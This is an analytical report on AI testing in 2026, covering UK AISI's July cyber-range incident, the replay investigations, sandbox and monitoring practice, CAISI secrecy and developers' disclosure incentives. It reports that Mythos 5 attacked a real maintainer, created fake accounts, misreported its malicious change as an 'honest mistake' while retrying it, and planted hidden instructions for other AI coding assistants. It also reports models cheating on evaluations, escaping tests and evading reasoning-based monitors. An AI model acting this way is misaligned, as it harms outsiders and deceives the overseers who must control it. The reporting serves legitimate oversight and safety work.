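### The July 2026 incident at UK AISI

Vetting and nondisclosure terms restrain people, but a model under test can do damage on its own. In July 2026 UK AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which models attempt hacking tasks. It ran seven models a total of 122 times, giving them the task of finding a protected piece of data. The institute had turned off the developers' cyber classifiers and deliberately left internet access open so that the models could download tools, as a human attacker would. Both choices were common practice,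 according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*.

Anthropic already offered Mythos 5 through Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme for defensive cybersecurity work, so it was no longer an unreleased model, as iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports. UK AISI stressed that the configurations it tested were not commercially available. But Glasswing customers also use Mythos 5 without the classifiers built into Fable 5, so their version may not have been very different from those UK AISI tested.

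In the most serious run, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it then concluded that the target network got its software from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It chose a project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test, submitted a malicious code change, and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to approve it. When people objected, Mythos 5 called the problem an "honest mistake", appeared to correct it, and then tried to add the malicious code again. It also planted hidden instructions for other people's AI coding assistants. The maintainer refused the change.

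Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

UK AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused its accounts and files. Nine in 43 is therefore an unreliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 would take such actions with nothing left over from earlier runs.

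Anthropic also examined the other eight Mythos 5 runs. XenoSpectrum reports that in six of them, the model repeatedly guessed at the evaluation computer's password. UK AISI had written in August that no agent attacked its systems. Both accounts could be right if that computer was inside the sandbox, the isolated environment the institute had given the model to work in.

UK AISI's security team noticed the activity on the morning of 28 July, when general monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff ended all the runs within an hour. But the misbehaviour had begun on 25 July, and the institute had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. It found no evidence of real-world harm, though it acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm. It alerted GitHub before publishing its report on 4 August,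 and the two worked together to remove what the agent had left behind.

Mistakes in the test contributed to the misbehavior. In some runs, the instructions wrongly prohibited the intended solution. Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in seven of ten such runs, according to XenoSpectrum. The institute also had not told the models to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. But Mythos 5 also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

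UK AISI admits that it didn't reconsider open internet access quickly enough as models improved. It had a recent reason to do so, having reported on 21 July that it found models cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

### What the replays showed

In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise. UK AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations on 23 October. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AISI, 2026) says it aimed to find out how alignment failures had contributed, where alignment means that a model reliably acts as intended and respects its limits. A central question was whether the model had attacked a real person only because it mistook them for a simulated one.

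Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the run from just before the attack. On long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers edited that summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, then let the model continue. A simulator supplied the internet's responses, so nothing reached the real internet. In separate copies of the conversation, they asked the model directly whether the attack was in scope and whether it would harm a real person.

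After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every replay the researchers observed, even with 16 edits. They then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and it still attacked in three of 25 replays. With so few replays, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The instruction was also in the model's summary, and it might have been more effective in a user's prompt.

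A simple mistake about the maintainer therefore can't explain the attack. The researchers think Mythos 5 was engaging in "motivated reasoning", because its clearly invalid arguments all supported the conclusion that let it continue. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers keep such files too. The researchers suspect that training favoured completing tasks, but they had no details of Anthropic's training and call their evidence indirect.

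Six of the seven models in the replays, all but Claude Opus 5.5, frequently continued the attack even though they stated, when asked, that it would harm real people. The replays started with an attack already under way, so they measure only whether a model will stop. To measure whether a model would start an attack, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed.

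| Model | Share of samples in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 | 0% |

A low attack rate doesn't always mean restraint. When GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 stopped short of attacking, their reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, so they might attack more often where it was easier. For Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, the reasoning was mostly that an attack would be harmful or out of scope.

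According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that improved alignment training may have helped the newer Claude models do better, while UK AISI can't rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised a test. UK AISI's doubt is reasonable, because the newer Claude models raised the possibility of an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of samples.

Only a few researchers at each organisation could read the complete transcripts during the investigation, because they contained confidential material. A larger group saw versions with sensitive details removed. UK AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, for a separate review.

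### What changed in testing practice

UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. By 1 October, with support from the NCSC, it had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed how it designs tests, and could resume most of its work, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open internet access is no longer standard in UK AISI's cyber testing. Under the plans UK AISI set out in August, staff must justify any internet connection, monitoring can block out-of-bounds actions, and extra checks confirm that the intended solution works.

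The July run exposed a weakness in live monitoring. If a monitor relies on the model's own reasoning, a model that has concluded that its target is simulated may look harmless. Järviniemi and colleagues note that, for this reason, Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in a similar incident at the company. Network controls are a more reliable defence because they don't depend on the model's reasoning.

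A sandbox prevents accidents only if it is actually cut off from real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests built by an outside partner. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four cases. It later searched about 481 million and found no others of similar severity. Testers could catch such errors earlier by trying to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox before each run.

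*Securing AI testing environments*, guidance the Australian government published in November 2026, recommends limiting permissions, using short-lived credentials and practising emergency shutdowns. It also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. The replays in which Mythos 5 ignored an explicit instruction support that warning.

A sandbox should also keep the testers' secrets from the model. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that an open-source agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and pieced together a timeline of some of its research, even though the institute had taken some countermeasures. Such leaks breach confidentiality, and a model that knows it is at UK AISI can easily guess that it is being tested.

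### Whether isolation makes tests less rigorous

Isolating a model from the internet has almost no effect on many tests, because a model doesn't need a connection to answer a question about a biological virus. It affects hacking tests more, because a model that can't download the right tool may fail a task it could complete with internet access. Testers can avoid much of this problem by supplying local copies of common tools or allowing connections only to approved addresses.

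Unexpected behaviour is harder to preserve in an isolated test. On a closed network, Mythos 5 could not have contacted a real maintainer, and UK AISI might have recorded only another failed run. The later simulations reproduced the behaviour in isolation, but the researchers built them after they knew what to look for.

Simulations also become less useful as models learn to recognise them. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of samples that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the other models. In Anthropic's own audits, awareness of being tested appeared to influence a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, up from 32% for Opus 5, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). The post criticises Anthropic for publishing little about how that awareness changed the model's behaviour.

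Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model has described its surroundings as simulated. In July, Mythos 5 described its target as simulated, but the target was a real person.

One compromise would be to let a model read from the internet but not write to it. The model could download tools and browse GitHub, but a gateway would hold any message, new account or code change until a person had reviewed it. Testers would see an attempted attack before it reached the maintainer. The gateway would need careful design, because even a request to read a web page can carry data out. Unanswered messages might also reveal the test to the model. But testers would learn more than on a closed network, at far less risk to outsiders than in July.

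## Who learns the results, and how independent the testers are

UK AISI published its report on the July incident a week after it stopped the runs. The public rarely learns this much this quickly. Testers usually give their findings to the developer first and then to a small group of officials. Since May 2026, the White House has sharply reduced what CAISI tells anyone else and has tightened its control of CAISI.

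### Where a finding goes

Developers normally learn the results first, because only they can fix the model. In 2025, UK AISI reported weaknesses to OpenAI for months before the public got the full account in September.

Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the NSA decides when to share the government's classified assessments with developers and researchers, as the Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) noted in a letter to the White House. A developer could therefore give the government a model to test and never learn the results.

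CAISI works with other departments and the intelligence agencies, so its results can be shared widely within the government without being published. Flaws that testers find in other people's software can go to GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse that the White House launched on 14 July under the order. The White House has not said which companies take part or on what terms, according to the *Complaint* (2026) that the non-profit Protect Democracy filed in a freedom-of-information suit.

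UK AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* concludes that UK AISI appears to have more influence within its government than CAISI does, although neither has regulatory powers.

The two institutes also have a memorandum of understanding on sharing research and model testing. How much they tell each other about unreleased models is not public. They sometimes publish together, as in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers a Chinese model.

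The public learns the results last, often through the developer's account of what the government found. On 12 June, Anthropic stated that no tester had found a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5. Three days earlier, it had disclosed in the model's system card that UK AISI had extended a jailbreak to long hacking tasks within days. Both statements can be true if the jailbreak worked on too few kinds of task to count as universal, but someone who read only the 12 June statement would think the safeguards had performed better than they had.

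### What the two institutes publish

| Subject | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| American models | Its own reports, such as the December 2026 results on GPT-6.2 Astra, and findings in developers' system cards | Joint reports with UK AISI in 2024; apparently none since June 2026 |
| Chinese models | Kimi K3, with CAISI | DeepSeek models (September 2025 and May 2026), GLM-5.2 and, with UK AISI, Kimi K3 (both July 2026) |
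| Test methods | Guidance on evaluating safeguards, research on new attacks | Draft guidance on measuring uplift, a chemistry benchmark with the company Scale AI |

Transformer points out that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found but none that CAISI found. CAISI may have reported vulnerabilities in confidence, or the companies may have left its findings out. Either way, outsiders have little basis for judging CAISI's work on American models.

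Outsiders can judge CAISI's work on Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) summarises a 21-page report on a model that anyone can download. CAISI found the model's general abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier, and its hacking abilities similar to those of the four-month-old Claude Opus 4.6. The model's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models' safeguards did.

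The report scores models on a scale where a 400-point gain multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. A model with a 50% chance of solving a task would have about a 91% chance after gaining 400 points. The report includes American models for comparison, but only ones already on the market.

### The American turn to secrecy

In May, six days after CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, the Commerce Department removed the announcement from its website, Rozen reported for Reuters. The link led to an error page and later to CAISI's home page. The department gave no explanation, according to Transformer, and CAISI went on testing.

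On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the executive order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented the order. These officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Journal's story. CAISI was to continue its evaluations internally. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

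During the pause, CAISI still released its GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July and the joint one on Kimi K3 on 23 July. These appear to be its last public assessments of particular models. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, according to the Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

That story's claim that CAISI has stopped publishing its research is too broad. In October, Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark for judging the risks of AI models in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first from that partnership. In November, CAISI asked for public comment on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft about measuring how much a model adds to what people can do without it. CAISI still publishes methods, but it no longer publishes its opinion of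 new American models.

The White House finished the order's testing framework on 1 August and planned to discuss it with industry on 4 August, but an official gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The framework is not classified, but an official, speaking of unclassified documents in general, told Axios that their status did not mean the administration was going to "broadcast them to everyone".

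Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four agencies on 1 September. The two sides reached an agreement later that month. But around the end of October the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

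### The case for secrecy and the replies

The Journal linked the pause to officials' growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The White House has also argued that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret, according to TechRadar's coverage of the suit.

This argument is serious when applied to test results. A detailed report on an unreleased model would show criminals and hostile states which model is most worth stealing or jailbreaking, and for which tasks. The argument would also explain why CAISI could still publish on GLM-5.2, since attackers can download that model and test it themselves.

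But UK AISI publishes results on American models, and developers publish their own capability scores. So when CAISI doesn't publish, the public misses less about the models than about what the American government thinks of them. Budd argued that public findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid insecure Chinese models. He asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible.

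Security is a much weaker reason to withhold the rules than to withhold the classified benchmark or the threshold. Protect Democracy is asking for the framework's text, the names of the participants, the terms they accepted, and the criteria for granting or refusing access to a model, but not for the benchmark or the threshold. Attackers might use a list of trusted partners to work out where to look for a powerful model, which is a reason to withhold names, but the selection criteria seem unlikely to help them.

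Protect Democracy also argues that secrecy hinders safety research. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By 26 August, OpenAI had published a 37-page report, and two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had published their own analysis. But researchers working on this kind of failure can't find out whether the government's framework tests for it, so they may duplicate its work or leave a gap they assume officials have covered.

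Other critics say that secret rules favour large firms. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework. Officials had previewed it with selected technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers.

The framework reportedly covers only closed models, which is an innocent reason for excluding open-source developers. The charge is more convincing for a small company with a closed model, which can't plan a release around a review whose terms it hasn't seen. It is also convincing for customers, because a small security firm can't show that it qualifies as a trusted partner if nobody has published the qualifications. Meanwhile, a larger rival with early access can start looking for flaws weeks sooner.

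Unpublished rules also have a drawback for large developers. Even a company that has read the rules will find it hard to show the public or Congress that officials have broken them.

### Whether the testers are independent

Developers can withdraw their cooperation, so testers have a reason to avoid upsetting them. An institute that publishes a harsh report may need the same company's next model a few months later. There is no public evidence that either institute has softened a finding for this reason. UK AISI has reported serious weaknesses in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards and still received later models. It did not get early access to Mythos 5.1, probably because of a request from the US government.

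CAISI's independence from its own government is more doubtful. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer says observers attributed the decision partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July. Johnson's *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* reports that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head. CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

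The White House has meanwhile become more closely involved with CAISI. In October, Reuters relayed a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage the centre. A White House official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This may be the same arrangement that was reported in October.

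Cairncross helped stop CAISI's public reports, and his office asked developers to let American testers go before the British and withheld the framework documents. If he also supervises CAISI's senior staff, an unwelcome result could be suppressed without anyone outside the government knowing it existed. Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the industry, though nobody has shown that this has happened.

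Others told the Associated Press that the move could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. Britain's experience partly supports this view. UK AISI belongs to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, about as close to the head of government as a testing body can be, and it still publishes. The instruction to keep quiet threatens CAISI's independence more than closeness to power does.

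More money would help. Transformer puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, which includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan that the Associated Press figure leaves out. UK AISI has nearly $90 million and more than three times the staff. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill that a House committee considered in June, would write CAISI's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. This would help protect the centre from a hostile administration, but would leave most of the funding gap with Britain.

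### The NSA as judge of its own threshold

The review under Executive Order 14409 has a different weakness. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. No outside expert can catch a mistake. A dangerous model could escape review if the threshold were too high, and developers would submit harmless models unnecessarily if it were too low.

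This slightly overstates the NSA's formal power, because the Treasury and CISA share in setting the threshold. In practice, though, they may do little to limit the NSA. *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (Brennan Center, 2026) points out that CISA has lost a third of its staff and that the Treasury lacks the expertise to lead a government-wide response to AI risks.

The Federation proposes that federally funded research and development centers assess the evaluations. These centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, work mainly for a government sponsor. They already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money. Officials with security clearances would still make the final decision.

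The proposal would increase independence from developers more than independence from the NSA. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors, and several candidates already work for the department. They could still catch technical errors, which is most of what the Federation wants, but might hesitate to challenge an important client. An extra assessor would also use up some of the 30 days.

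Under the Federation's other proposal, which is easier to adopt, NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. This would answer much of the complaint about favouritism without revealing anything about the benchmark.

### How a reported weakness took Fable 5 off the market

The strongest action the government has taken over a weakness in a model began with research at Amazon rather than with government testers. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took his researchers' findings about Fable 5 to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials, according to The Next Web's *Amazon’s CEO reportedly triggered the government crackdown* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) notes that Bessent does not directly oversee AI testing.

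The two sides disagree about what happened next, on Friday 12 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports both accounts. An administration official said colleagues had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to cooperate and that the administration acted reluctantly, according to Fortune (2026).

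Anthropic received the export-control directive at 5:21 p.m. Its ban on foreign nationals also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company then disabled both models for everyone, and users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new model releases. Anthropic still supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, provided the process is transparent, fair and based in statute.

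The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to strengthen its safeguards and cooperate more with the government, according to MeriTalk. Lutnick wrote that officials had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026), which is a much vaguer condition than fixing a jailbreak.

Official testing seems to have mattered little in the decision to suspend Fable 5. American testers and UK AISI had attacked the model's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. CAISI appears to have tested it again days before the suspension, but Transformer concludes that CAISI's evaluations had little influence. The classified review under the executive order could not have helped, because the government had only had ten days to set it up.

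The administration delayed GPT-5.6's release and then approved it, although UK AISI had kept finding universal jailbreaks. OpenAI could work on the reported jailbreaks before launch, while Fable 5 had already been released. Still, a developer comparing the two cases could not tell which kinds of weakness would lead to a ban.

### Whether developers will keep disclosing weaknesses

A developer that fears restrictions has a reason to tell the government less, but it also has to consider what happens if officials hear about the weakness from someone else. Let *a* be the chance of restrictions if the developer discloses a weakness, *q* the chance that the government otherwise learns of it from another source, and *b* the chance of restrictions in that case. If the developer cares only about avoiding restrictions, it should disclose when

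a < q × b.

Suppose a developer faces a 5% risk of restrictions if it discloses a weakness, and a 50% risk if someone else reports it first. If outsiders have a 20% chance of finding and reporting the weakness, staying silent carries a 10% risk, so disclosing is safer. If their chance is only 5%, staying silent carries a 2.5% risk and is safer than disclosing.

On this reasoning, a cautious company would disclose the weaknesses that others will probably find anyway and keep quiet about obscure ones, so testers would not hear about the weaknesses that are hardest for them to find themselves. In practice, though, developers also want help fixing weaknesses, which gives them a reason to disclose, and an employee might report a weakness that the company had concealed.

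Officials can change the calculation by improving independent testing, which raises *q*, and by promising developers time to repair any weakness they disclose, which lowers *a*. CAISI is badly placed to make that promise. It belongs to the same department as the Bureau of Industry and Security, which issued the directive against Anthropic, and CAISI had little say in that decision. American aviation handles a similar problem by having pilots send confidential safety reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. UK AISI is closer to NASA's position because it can't restrict a model, but a developer would still want to know what it shares with Washington.

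Public disclosures have continued so far. In July, weeks after the Fable 5 directive, OpenAI published a system card that included UK AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, and Anthropic published its draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks. This is mildly reassuring, but a nervous developer would probably cut back first on the vulnerability records it shares privately, and outsiders could not tell if it did.
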